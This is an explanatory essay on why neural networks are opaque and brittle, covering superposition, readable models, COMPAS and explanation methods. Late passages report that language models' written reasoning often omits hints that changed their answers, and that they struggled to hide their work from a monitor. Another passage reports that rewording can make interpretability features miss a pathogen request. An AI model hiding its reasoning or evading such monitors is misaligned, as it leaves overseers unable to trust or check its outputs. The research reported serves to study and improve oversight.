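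### What adversarial training removes

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tries to connect superposition with non-robust features. Elimadi used toy networks like those of Gorton and Lewis but divided the 100 features into 30 strong and 70 weak ones. The weak features stood for non-robust features because a small alteration could easily swamp them. Adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four settings tested, while networks with ordinary training kept all 100 features at two of those settings.

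On this account, adversarial training makes a network abandon features that an attacker can easily change, and superposition falls because the network has fewer features to store. The drop in superposition would then be at least partly a side effect of robustness, and the deeper problem would be reliance on non-robust features.

The perfect match is less impressive than it sounds because Elimadi made the strong features 30 times as large as the weak ones. In the setting where features were rarest, an attack could have a length of about 1, while a weak feature never exceeded 0.2. Keeping the weak features would have done little for the network's performance, since an attack could be about five times as large as any of them. Features in photographs presumably vary in strength without dividing so neatly into two groups. Elimadi accepts that the idea needs testing on real networks.

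A second study, Elimadi's *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (September 2026), used a real network, though a small and old one. The network was GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million weights. Elimadi continued training several copies of it on the same text, one in the ordinary way and the rest adversarially. The attacks altered the numbers that represent each word inside the model, not the words themselves.

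The copies then completed sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". All of them got more than 99% right. The most robust copy had 1,196 autoencoder features active at the important words, compared with 1,612 in the ordinary copy.

Having fewer active features may not make the model's computation easier to follow. To test whether it does, Elimadi looked for a circuit, a set of connections that is enough to reproduce the behaviour. Elimadi kept the most important connections as they were, gave all the others the values they would have if the names in the sentence were swapped, and measured how much of the model's preference for the right name remained. The table shows how many connections each of the two copies needed.

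| Share of the preference reproduced | Ordinary copy | Most robust copy |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The search added connections in large steps, so the exact numbers may be somewhat lower. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 such connections, so a nearly complete account of this one behaviour took about half of them in the ordinary copy and about 6% in the robust one. Robust copies also needed fewer connections at 90% and 95% when Elimadi varied the strength of the adversarial training or used a different collection of text.

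The robust copy has no advantage for someone who wants only a rough account, and at 70% it is worse. But a rough account has limited use when mistakes are dangerous, because the causes of a rare failure could lie in the part it leaves out. The comparison is the best evidence so far that training for robustness can make a language model's computation easier to trace, though it comes from one simple task on which both copies performed equally well. On a second task, choosing a later year, the robust copy scored lower, at 0.44 against 0.67. Even 2,000 connections are a lot for a person to follow.

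### Whether neurons are really mixed

In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* challenged the assumption that networks are hard to read because of superposition. Cammarata helped discover the evidence that convinced many researchers of superposition, and now thinks they misread it.

InceptionV1, an early image network, was one source of that evidence, because people could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained it with changes that engineers have since adopted to help deep networks learn. With the same amount of training data and the same network size, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. The small versions had neurons for broader concepts, such as one for many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for particular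 cars. The theory of superposition implies that a small network will instead combine unrelated things in one neuron.

Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs. Many of the apparent exceptions were neurons that had spread from one pattern to its neighbours. One that began by detecting the letters "iy" went on to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

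Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and how much of a neuron's weaker activity is included. But other researchers had reached compatible conclusions by different methods. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's computation can be described as compactly with neurons as with features from a sparse autoencoder. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, that people can describe neurons concisely and predict when they will be active. A year earlier, one of its co-authors, Owen Lewis, had argued together with Gorton that superposition causes adversarial examples.

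In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in a Llama model is active for both a password-cracking program and the Bible, and in both cases it adds the name "John", for John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The mixture looks arbitrary if only the neuron's activity is considered. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changes to many neurons, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact.

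These findings weaken the case that superposition makes networks opaque, but they do not rule out interference. The theory predicts that few overlapping features will be present together on ordinary inputs. Features can also overlap even if every neuron has a clear function, because a feature may be a direction that involves many neurons. Stevinson and colleagues point out that ResNet-18 chooses between 1,000 categories using 512 numbers, and 1,000 directions cannot all be at right angles in 512 dimensions. If Cammarata is right, though, most of that overlap may be between related things, such as two breeds of dog, which would make it less useful to an attacker who wanted a network to misclassify a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

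Clear neurons would not be enough to make a large model understandable either. Tigges and colleagues tested how many neurons a model needs for each token, which is a word or part of a word, by keeping only the most active ones and switching off the rest. In one Qwen model, keeping about 8% of the neurons in the parts they tested increased prediction error by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), applied the same limit on added error to 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed for each token rose about 20-fold because the largest model has many more neurons.

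Søgaard illustrated this difficulty with a tree of a million conditions, each in plain English. Thousands of clearly labelled neurons don't much help a radiologist who wants the reason for one reading, unless someone can condense them into a short and accurate account. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) notes that one purpose of looking inside models is to anticipate what they will do in unexpected situations. The labels may be least reliable in those situations, where they matter most, because a description that fits a neuron's behaviour on ordinary text may not fit its behaviour on an input designed to mislead the model.

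### What a partly shared cause would imply

The evidence supports a limited link between opacity and brittleness. Adversarial training often makes image networks rely on features that people can recognise, and it made one behaviour of a small language model easier to trace. Reliance on non-robust features is a more convincing common cause than superposition, because it directly explains why people cannot see what the network is using and why a small change to the input can alter its answer. Superposition can create vulnerability in networks built to have it, but it is unknown how much it does so in ordinary networks, and researchers now dispute its role in opacity.

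Even a limited link between opacity and brittleness would be useful to engineers. They could consider adversarial training as a way to make a model easier to inspect, not only as a defence. Knowledge of the network's internal structure could also help them find attacks, as it did when Stevinson and colleagues calculated the most damaging alterations from the overlaps between features. But if superposition does turn out to be a major cause, removing it will reduce how much the network can store. Gorton and Lewis expect this trade-off to be unavoidable, though Bereska and colleagues' results suggest that a larger network might avoid some of the loss.

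Even if opacity and adversarial examples share a cause, that cause would not explain most of the other failures that matter in high-stakes use. If engineers removed all interference from the pneumonia model that relied on hooks at the edges of X-rays, it could still rely on the hooks. One neuron might then respond only to the hooks, which would make the fault easier to find. Similarly, a car's network can have clear, robust features for everything in its training data but none for a truck reversing towards it.

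Opacity also has causes of its own, mainly the size of the network. Networks that gained features from adversarial training may even have contained more to understand afterwards.

Researchers could test how far opacity and brittleness overlap by attacking Cammarata's two versions of InceptionV1 with the same methods. The versions differ greatly in how interpretable their last layers are, but not in size or training data. If the version with clear neurons proved much harder to fool, that would be strong evidence that whatever made the original hard to interpret also made it brittle. If both were equally easy to fool, engineers would have little reason to expect clearer neurons to make networks safer from attack.

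## Using a readable model or explaining an opaque one

Engineers who want to make a system less opaque can build a readable model, which is simple enough for a person to follow its whole computation. Or they can keep an opaque model and add a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model gives its output. Neither remedy is meant to make a model less brittle, but both might help people find brittleness. For example, someone who can see that a model relies on hooks at the edges of X-rays can predict where it will fail.

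### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin (2018; final journal version 2019) made the best-known case for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She uses "explanation" to mean a second, simpler model that imitates the opaque one. If the imitation matched the original on every input, people could use the imitation instead. So if an opaque model is necessary, any simpler explanation of it must be wrong on some inputs. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case in ten, and a defendant assessed by the model cannot tell whether theirs is one of those cases.

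An imitation can also give the right outputs for the wrong reasons. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica fitted a formula to COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida. Race affected the result even after the formula took account of age and criminal record, so ProPublica concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that the formula was linear and that COMPAS probably is not. Black defendants in the data were younger and had more previous offences, so the race term in a linear formula could be correcting for errors in how the formula handled age. In lecture slides with the same title as her paper, Rudin reports that her group could predict COMPAS scores about as well without race as with it. This does not settle whether the scores are fair, but it shows that an accurate imitation can lead people to a false conclusion.

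Rudin's argument is strongest against explanations that claim to summarise a whole model. A narrower statement can be exactly true, even if it leaves out nearly everything about how the network works. For example, an engineer can cover the hook on an X-ray and report that the network's answer changes.

But many explanations leave out too much to be useful. Rudin shows saliency maps, which highlight the most important pixels, for a photograph of a Siberian husky. The map for the answer "husky" looks almost the same as the map for "transverse flute". Opacity also makes it hard to combine a score with other facts. The COMPAS score does not include the seriousness of the current charge, which a judge is supposed to consider separately, but Rudin suspects that many judges do not know it is left out.

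Opacity can hide mistakes in the data too. In 2016 a parole board in New York denied parole to Glenn Rodríguez, who had a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation, because of a high COMPAS score. The New York Times' *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017) reports that he found a mistake in one of the inputs to the score. But the company that makes COMPAS kept its weights secret, so he could not show how much the mistake had affected the score, and he had to go back to the board with the same score. The board granted him parole in 2017. Rudin blames the original refusal on the mistake. She may be right, but outsiders cannot check without the weights.

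Data-entry mistakes are likely when a score needs many entries. According to Rudin's slides, staff enter 137 factors by hand for each COMPAS survey. If each entry has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99¹³⁷, or about 75%. For a model with three inputs, it is about 3%. The protection comes from having few inputs, which is common in readable models but not guaranteed. Wrong entries have also distorted transparent scores, and in at least one case a dangerous person went free as a result and committed a murder while on bail.

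Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must trade off, at least when each input means something by itself, as age does. People accept these drawbacks because they believe that opaque models are more accurate. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on the same data. Interpretable results helped more, because the team could use them to find and correct problems in the data.

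Rudin also gives a reason to expect that accurate readable models exist. Many different models usually fit a limited dataset almost equally well, and if that set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. This is the underspecification that worried D'Amour and colleagues, so a readable model may match an opaque one on held-out data but do better or worse when conditions change.

### Three rules and 137 factors

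Rudin's main example is a model that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, produced it from the Broward County data with an algorithm called CORELS. This is the whole model:

1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences, predict an arrest.
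3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three previous offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

For a 22-year-old with three previous offences, the model predicts an arrest. For a 30-year-old with the same record, it does not.

CORELS looks for the list with the lowest value of

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

Here λ is the penalty for each rule. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be worth including. Checking every possible list would take far too long, so CORELS discards them in groups. Suppose the best list so far has three rules and gets 34% of cases wrong, for a total of 0.37. If the first two rules of another list already get 36% of all cases wrong, its total will be at least 0.38 whatever comes next, so CORELS can skip every list that begins with those two rules. Once it has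 examined or discarded every list, it can certify that the best one it found has the lowest possible total on the training data among lists built from the conditions the researchers supplied.

On defendants not used in training, the rule lists were right 66.5% of the time on average, and COMPAS 66.0%. In Broward County, COMPAS's secrecy and 137 factors did not make it more accurate. COMPAS is secret rather than complex, and experts designed it by hand, so this comparison is not evidence about deep learning. More relevantly, the rule lists also matched the accuracy of random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees and are hard to read. But the rule lists and COMPAS were both wrong for about a third of defendants. The readable models may have matched the others only because arrests are so hard to predict from the available facts, and the result could differ on a task with stronger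 patterns.

For a man with no previous offences, the list's prediction switches from arrest to no arrest on his 21st birthday, although nothing important about him has changed. This is a kind of brittleness, even in a model of four lines. Because the model is readable, anyone can see the fault, and a lawyer can point to it in court. But nobody can tell by reading the list whether it would work in another state or another decade. Angelino and colleagues also warn against using such lists to make policy, because the lists do not account for causes or for the fact that some mistakes are worse than others.

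### Newer tests of the cost in accuracy

Tests from 2025 and 2026 partly support Rudin. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) compared many methods on four large collections of tabular data, or data arranged like a spreadsheet. The table shows average accuracy in per cent for four of these methods. Logistic regression uses a simple weighted sum of the inputs. An explainable boosting machine learns a separate curve for each input and adds up the results, so a person can look at every curve. CatBoost combines many decision trees and is opaque. TabICLv2 is a foundation model, a large network trained in advance to make predictions about tables it has not seen.

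| Collection (datasets) | Logistic regression | Explainable boosting machine | CatBoost | TabICLv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-18 (69) | 76.4 | 84.0 | 84.9 | 87.2 |
| TabArena-Lite (38) | 80.6 | 86.5 | 86.6 | 88.0 |
| TALENT (181) | 73.8 | 77.9 | 79.9 | 83.0 |
| BeyondArena (98) | 78.0 | 82.5 | 82.4 | 83.9 |

The explainable boosting machine was never more than two points behind CatBoost, the kind of opaque model Rudin had in mind. But it was 1.4 to 5.1 points behind the foundation model, a kind of model that did not exist when she wrote. A five-point gap means one extra mistake in every 20 cases, which could matter a great deal in medicine. The tests used at most 1,600 training rows per dataset, so they are weak evidence about tasks with far more data.

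Averages also hide large differences between datasets. In *XNNTab* (2025), logistic regression scored 0.70 on one dataset, where 1 is perfect, against 0.72 for XGBoost, an opaque tree method. On another dataset, logistic regression scored 0.36 and XGBoost scored 0.97. A decision tree, which is also readable, scored 0.93 there, so much of the gap came from choosing the wrong readable model.

Eisenberg and colleagues propose a compromise whose scores came within 0.3 to 1.6 points of the foundation model's. For each new case, the foundation model picks up to 400 similar training cases, and the method fits a weighted sum to them. The prediction comes from that sum, so a person can check how much each input contributed, but not why the foundation model chose those cases. The researchers warn that an input with a weight of zero may still have affected the choice. As with the concept bottleneck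 model that judged digits by their colour, a fault could lie in the opaque part that feeds the readable one.

None of these scores measures brittleness. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 readable methods for it on 216 datasets, with some test data that differed systematically from the training data. When the task was to predict a quantity, explainable boosting machines stayed at the top under these shifts. Decision trees and polynomial formulas dropped in the rankings, while some plain linear models held up better than their ordinary scores suggested. Readable models therefore differ in how robust they are to such shifts, and a buyer has to test for this. The study did not include opaque models, so it cannot show whether readable ones are more robust.

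### When the inputs are pixels or words

Rudin's evidence comes mostly from tabular data, and readable models do well there for a reason given in *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026). The columns of a table have no order in space or time that a network could use, so a model that treats each column separately loses little. A pixel or a fragment of sound means nothing alone, and deep networks generally outperform other models on images and audio when there is plenty of data.

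Rudin's group helped develop 2HELPS2B, a scoring system that estimates a hospital patient's risk of a seizure. A patient gets one point for having had a seizure before and two for brief rhythmic discharges in a recording of brain activity, and a total of three means a risk of 50%. According to her slides, the score was as accurate as opaque models, held up on 2,111 patients from several hospitals, and cut monitoring time per patient by 63.6%. But doctors read the recordings, so the model only had to add up points for patterns that people had already recognised and named.

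For images, Rudin recommends networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures. Such a network might classify a bird as a clay-colored sparrow because the bird's head and throat resemble those of sparrows in the training pictures. The network uses these comparisons to reach its answer, and early versions were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on. But the network still calculates how similar two heads are in a way that a person cannot follow.

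Other computer scientists see transparent methods as a complement to deep learning. In Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?*, they say that such methods can work well on facts already extracted from raw data, but are worse at extracting them. For language, no readable model performs nearly as well as the leading chatbots. For control, whether a readable model is enough depends on what the sensors supply. A short formula can set a car's speed from the measured distance to the car in front, but a controller that steers from camera images first has to interpret them.

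### Faults that people found by looking

The best-known argument for looking inside a model comes from medicine. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. But a readable model trained on the same data contained the rule that asthma *lowers* the risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used the rule to send these patients home would have denied them the care that lowered their risk. The researchers suspected that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, so they decided not to use them on patients.

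Rich Caruana, who had worked on the networks, described the case with colleagues in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). They trained a newer, readable model on pneumonia data, and it also rated asthma patients as low-risk. Because the model added up a separate contribution for each input, doctors could find the contribution for asthma and correct it.

Testing on held-back patients would not have revealed this fault, because the pattern held for them too. The fault would have caused harm only after the model changed how hospitals treated people, a distribution shift caused by the model itself. People caught it in time because they could read the model and knew that asthma is dangerous for someone with pneumonia. They might have accepted an equally misleading rule about an obscure blood test.

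In 1991, Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, was training a neural network to steer a Humvee by recording how he drove. According to Scientific American, the vehicle suddenly swerved as it approached a bridge, and he had to grab the wheel to avoid a crash. What the network had learned was spread across its weights in a way he could not decipher. He had to test extensively how it responded to different images before he discovered that it had been using roadside grass to judge the direction of the road.

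Pomerleau found his explanation by testing inputs and outputs, so testing a model and explaining it overlap. Evaluators can measure brittleness by counting failures, and if they vary one thing at a time, such as the grass, they can also learn what the model relies on. Pomerleau, though, looked for a cause only because the Humvee had nearly crashed.

Explanations can also help engineers repair a learned controller. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) describes research on robots that learn by imitating demonstrations. The researchers estimated how much each demonstration had helped or harmed the robot's performance, dropped the harmful ones, and got state-of-the-art results with only 33% of the data. Estimating each demonstration's effect reduces the robot's training-opacity.

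Orgad and colleagues consider such successes a small part of interpretability research. At a 2025 workshop on practical uses of interpretability, 21.8% of submitted papers had at least one reviewer who complained that the work lacked practical value. Rewriting the prompt or retraining the model is often a better way to change a language model's behavior than methods based on its internals. But Orgad and colleagues argue that interpretability can explain why failures such as adversarial brittleness happen, while ordinary tests can only detect them.

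### Maps that change when the prediction does not

An explanation can mislead people about a model that is working correctly. Suppose a model computes 2a + b from two pixels, where a is 0.1 and b is 0.5, so the output is 0.7. A common explanation method multiplies each pixel's value by the output's sensitivity to it. This gives contributions of 0.2 and 0.5, so b looks more important. Then a new camera records every pixel 1 unit brighter, and the engineers subtract 3 from the output to compensate. The pixels are now 1.1 and 1.5, and the output is 2.2 + 1.5 − 3, which is still 0.7. But the contributions are now 2.2 and 1.5, so a looks more important.

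*How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) cites an experiment in which a constant shift in the input made several kinds of saliency map wrong, although the network's predictions stayed the same. It also cites the opposite failure, in which maps for trained networks looked strikingly similar to maps for untrained networks with random weights. Rudin notes that saliency maps tend to highlight edges. A radiologist could therefore find a map convincing because it outlines the lung, even if it shows nothing about what the network learned.

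Nobody has a list of correct explanations to check these maps against. Schuster and Boge therefore propose to judge explanations by their consistency. Let z₁ and z₂ be two cases, each consisting of an input and the model's output, and let X(z) be the explanation that a method gives for case z. A robust method should meet two conditions:

if d′(z₁, z₂) < ε, then d(X(z₁), X(z₂)) < δ

if d′(z₁, z₂) > ε′, then d(X(z₁), X(z₂)) > δ′

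Here d′ measures how different two cases are, d measures how different two explanations are, and people choose the limits to suit the purpose. Similar cases should get similar explanations, and different cases should get different ones. If several methods meet these conditions, they should also agree about the same case. In some studies, LIME and SHAP, two popular methods that estimate how much each input contributed to an output, rarely agreed.

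These conditions matter for brittleness because a case includes the output. A stop sign looks much the same with a few stickers on it, but if the stickers make the network classify it as a speed limit sign, the two images are different cases and need different explanations. A method that explained both the same way would hide the network's weakness. Meeting the conditions is only a minimum requirement, since several consistent methods can all be wrong. Schuster and Boge's paper is purely conceptual, so it does not show how often explanations that meet the conditions are correct.

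### Explanations of language models

Researchers often study a language model's internals through a substitute, such as a sparse autoencoder's short list of labelled features. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether these lists stay the same when someone rewords a sentence. In one example, the strongest features concern cultivating a pathogen, so a safety auditor would block the request. After a small change of wording, the strongest features concern workplace culture, and the auditor would let the request through.

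Ladner and Althoff tested small open models from five families. In GPT-2, replacing one word with a synonym preserved roughly 11 of the 20 strongest features in an average layer, and rephrasing the whole sentence preserved about 5. In Gemma 2 2B, a newer model, about 18 and 14 remained with the same kind of stand-in. Paraphrases they didn't try might change more features.

To get a guarantee, the researchers used formal verification, which proves a limit for every input in a range instead of testing examples. They calculated how far the stand-in could differ from the part of GPT-2 it was meant to reproduce, across the range of activity that synonyms could cause. The gap grew in later layers, arguably until the features could no longer be meaningfully interpreted. Retraining one autoencoder to reduce the gap cut the proven limit on its error by about 90%. Even then, they could guarantee only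 that two or three of the top 20 features would remain.

Some of the instability comes from GPT-2 itself rather than the stand-ins. GPT-2 changed its prediction of the next token after 21% of the single-synonym changes, and an accurate explanation should change when the model's behaviour does. Counting the features that remain therefore cannot distinguish a poor explanation from a brittle model. Brittleness can also make a model harder to explain, because an accurate explanation changes from one wording to the next. The neuron-based methods of Arora and colleagues do not need a stand-in, but an auditor would still want to know whether the descriptions they produce stay the same when the text is reworded.

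Language models can also give reasons in words, and many write out their reasoning before they answer. To test whether this text reflects how the model reached its answer, researchers add a hint to a question and, if the answer changes, check whether the text mentions the hint. Miles Turpin and colleagues, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), gave models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. Anthropic researchers ran similar tests in 2025 on models trained to reason at length. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

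Developers have since replaced those models, but results from 2026 are similar. The models that Asadi and colleagues tested described details of images they had never received, so those details cannot have been the real basis for their answers.

The written reasoning is still useful for some purposes. A model can follow a simple hint without writing anything down, but when a problem is too hard to solve without intermediate steps, it has to do part of the computation in the text. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that models struggled to hide what they were doing from a monitor in such cases. The text is therefore better evidence about a long calculation than about why a model preferred one job applicant to another, which is the kind of decision people most often want to challenge.

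### Contesting a decision

Opacity can wrong a person even when a model is reliable. If a model decides correctly for 99% of 10,000 applicants, its record may justify using it, but the other 100 still get the wrong decision. The record does not identify them, so each of them needs information about their own case.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define contestability as giving a person information they can use as grounds for demanding that a decision be revoked. To justify a review, the information only has to show that an error is a serious possibility, not prove that one occurred. They distinguish this from recourse, which is advice on how to get a better decision next time. For example, an applicant has recourse if they learn that one more internship would have led to an interview, but has grounds to contest the decision if they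 learn that being white would have.

Both examples are counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the input that would have changed the output. They are easy to produce and understand, and finding them doesn't require looking inside the model. But a model can reject a black woman whom it would still have rejected if she were white or if she were a man, but would have accepted if she were both. Ruling out discrimination therefore requires checking combinations of changes as well as single ones. With ten characteristics that should not matter, each either changed or left alone, there are 1,023 possible changes to check. The organisation that made the decision also has a motive to disclose only harmless explanations.

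Huang and Grote therefore suggest letting people ask the model a limited number of their own questions. This would have helped Rodríguez, who already knew which entry was wrong. Running COMPAS again with the correct entry would have shown him the effect without revealing the secret weights. It would have helped him much less if he had not known about the mistake, because counterfactual explanations are a poor way to discover errors in the data. Huang and Grote also set aside cases in which a person makes the final decision, as the board did in his. Rodríguez would still have had to find out how much the score had influenced the board.

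American courts have not always accepted that a secret score wrongs a defendant. Loyola University Chicago describes the case of Eric Loomis, who received a six-year sentence based partly on a COMPAS score. He argued that the formula's secrecy violated his right to due process because he could not properly challenge it. Wisconsin's supreme court rejected the argument in 2016, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

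Some critics say a right to explanation holds machines to a higher standard than people. Pierre Baldi, a machine-learning researcher, told Scientific American that people trust their brains all the time without knowing how they work. But an appeal court can examine a judge's written reasons, and overturn the decision if they are bad, without knowing how the judge's brain works. A score comes with no reasons unless someone supplies them, and a false explanation could persuade a person to drop a good case.

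### The duties in European law

European law treats explanation and robustness as separate duties. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people subject to certain fully automated decisions the right to have a person intervene, to express their point of view and to contest the decision.

The AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, which include many tools used in hiring, lending and criminal justice. Article 13 requires developers to make such a system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use that output properly. The instructions must state how accurate and robust the system is, and any known circumstances that could affect its accuracy or robustness. Article 86 lets a person affected by a decision ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the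 decision and of the decision's main elements. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and lists adversarial examples among the weaknesses developers may have to address.

After a postponement, Articles 13 and 15 apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those for hiring or lending, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain products that EU safety laws already cover. It is less clear when Article 86 takes effect. Its original date was 2 August 2026, and the postponement does not mention it. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those do not apply until December 2027, so people may be unable to rely on it before then. These articles do not apply directly to cars, which have their own safety laws, and the Act excludes purely military systems.

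A developer could meet the duty of robustness with a model nobody understands, or the duty of transparency with one that fails in a new hospital. Neither Article 13 nor Article 86 requires a readable model. Rudin complained that the older data protection law did not make clear whether explanations had to be accurate, and warned that poor explanations could undermine the law. She suggested forbidding opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable model exists. More mildly, she proposed requiring organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. Buyers could then see how much accuracy they would lose by choosing a readable model.

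## How far a record of success can justify trust without understanding

In 2020 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, asked people to imagine that they had cancer and could choose between an AI surgeon that cured 90% of its patients but could not explain how it worked and a human surgeon who could explain but cured only 80%. He asked whether they would want the AI surgeon to be illegal. Anyone who says no accepts that a good enough record can justify trust in a system nobody understands.

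Hinton also shares Pierre Baldi's view that people rely on brains they cannot explain. The University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives* gives the example of a handwritten number, which both people and networks can read without being able to explain how.

### Where the 90% comes from

A surgeon's cure rate means little unless we know how hard the cases were. In *The AI/ML Wars*, the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo (2022) points out that the human surgeon may have treated the most difficult cases. Suppose the AI operates on 900 easy cases and cures 95% of them, and on 100 hard cases and cures 45%, for an overall rate of 90%. The human operates on 400 easy cases and cures 98%, and on 600 hard cases and cures 68%, for an overall rate of 80%. The human is better at both easy and hard cases, but someone comparing only the overall rates would choose the AI.

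A randomised trial prevents this, because chance decides which surgeon each patient gets. Mayo quotes two groups of researchers who prefer such trials to explanations of medical AI. One group, writing in a Lancet journal in 2021, compared AI to acetaminophen, a painkiller that many trials have shown to be safe and effective, although scientists still disagree about how it works. A trial of Hinton's surgeons would need only about 200 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between cure rates of 90% and 80%, and nobody would need to look inside the AI.

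The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has always trusted treatments for their record of success without understanding how they work. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* repeats two of his examples. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they have used lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century but are still unsure why it works. London added that relying on a plausible explanation can do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because a theory of breast cancer implied that removing more tissue would prevent recurrence, until trials showed that the theory was false.

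*The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) grants the comparison with drugs some force but objects that medicine is also a relationship between people. An opaque system leaves patients without answers to important questions about their treatment, even if it cures more of them. London called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" because less accurate models lead to more deaths. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* replies that doctors may prefer a system they can interpret to a more accurate one they cannot. If so, designers have a practical reason to build interpretable systems, because an accurate system does not help patients whose doctors ignore it.

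A drug's record of success can also stay relevant for longer than a model's. A lithium tablet has the same composition in every hospital and every year, and human bodies change slowly, so a trial of lithium remains informative for decades. But a model may be used on images from a new make of scanner next month, or its developer may replace it.

### Reliability as a justification

Philosophers call the view behind Hinton's question reliabilism. In Alvin Goldman's 1979 version, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer understands the process. Durán (2026) extends this to algorithms in *Beyond Transparency* and calls the result computational reliabilism. On this view, people are justified in believing an algorithm's output if the system that produced it gives correct outputs most of the time over an appropriate range of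 cases.

Durán does not think a high score is enough to show this. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish criminals from other people by their faces. It scored 0.954 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When they shuffled the labels and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had not simply memorised the photographs. Durán still denies that the network's output would justify anyone in believing that a person is a criminal. Crime depends on laws and social circumstances, and the study did not connect these to facial features such as the distance between the eyes.

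Shuffling the labels also does not rule out the simpler possibility that the network relied on some incidental difference between the photographs of criminals and the others, because shuffling would destroy that pattern too. Wu and Zhang tried to control for lighting, angle and clothing, but they could control only for differences they had thought of.

Durán therefore looks for three kinds of evidence that a system is reliable. The first is technical, such as how the developers collected the data and whether the system still works in a different setting. The second is scientific, such as whether the system uses accepted theories and expert knowledge. The third is social, such as whether other researchers have repeated the results and debated them. People trust a microscope on similar grounds, because it follows the laws of optics, a trained person is using it, and a community of experts can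 dispute what that person reports. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, lacked much of this evidence. Its makers had not tested the software thoroughly, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup to stop a software fault from giving patients massive overdoses.

This checklist is sensible, but Durán acknowledges that it does not specify how much weight a hospital should give each item. The scientific evidence is also hard to get for a deep network. Engineers can write the laws of optics into a simulation, but a network that learns from examples may or may not have picked up the relevant medical knowledge, and finding out can require examining its internal workings.

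Even when a system is reliable, its output alone may not justify a decision. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) applied computational reliabilism to medicine. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, they concluded that an algorithm's output should rarely be a sufficient reason for a diagnosis or treatment, and that a doctor should interpret it in light of the patient's situation. Bjerring and Busch, however, argue that if AI systems become more accurate and reliable than doctors, doctors will have a prima facie duty to bring their verdicts into line with the AI's.

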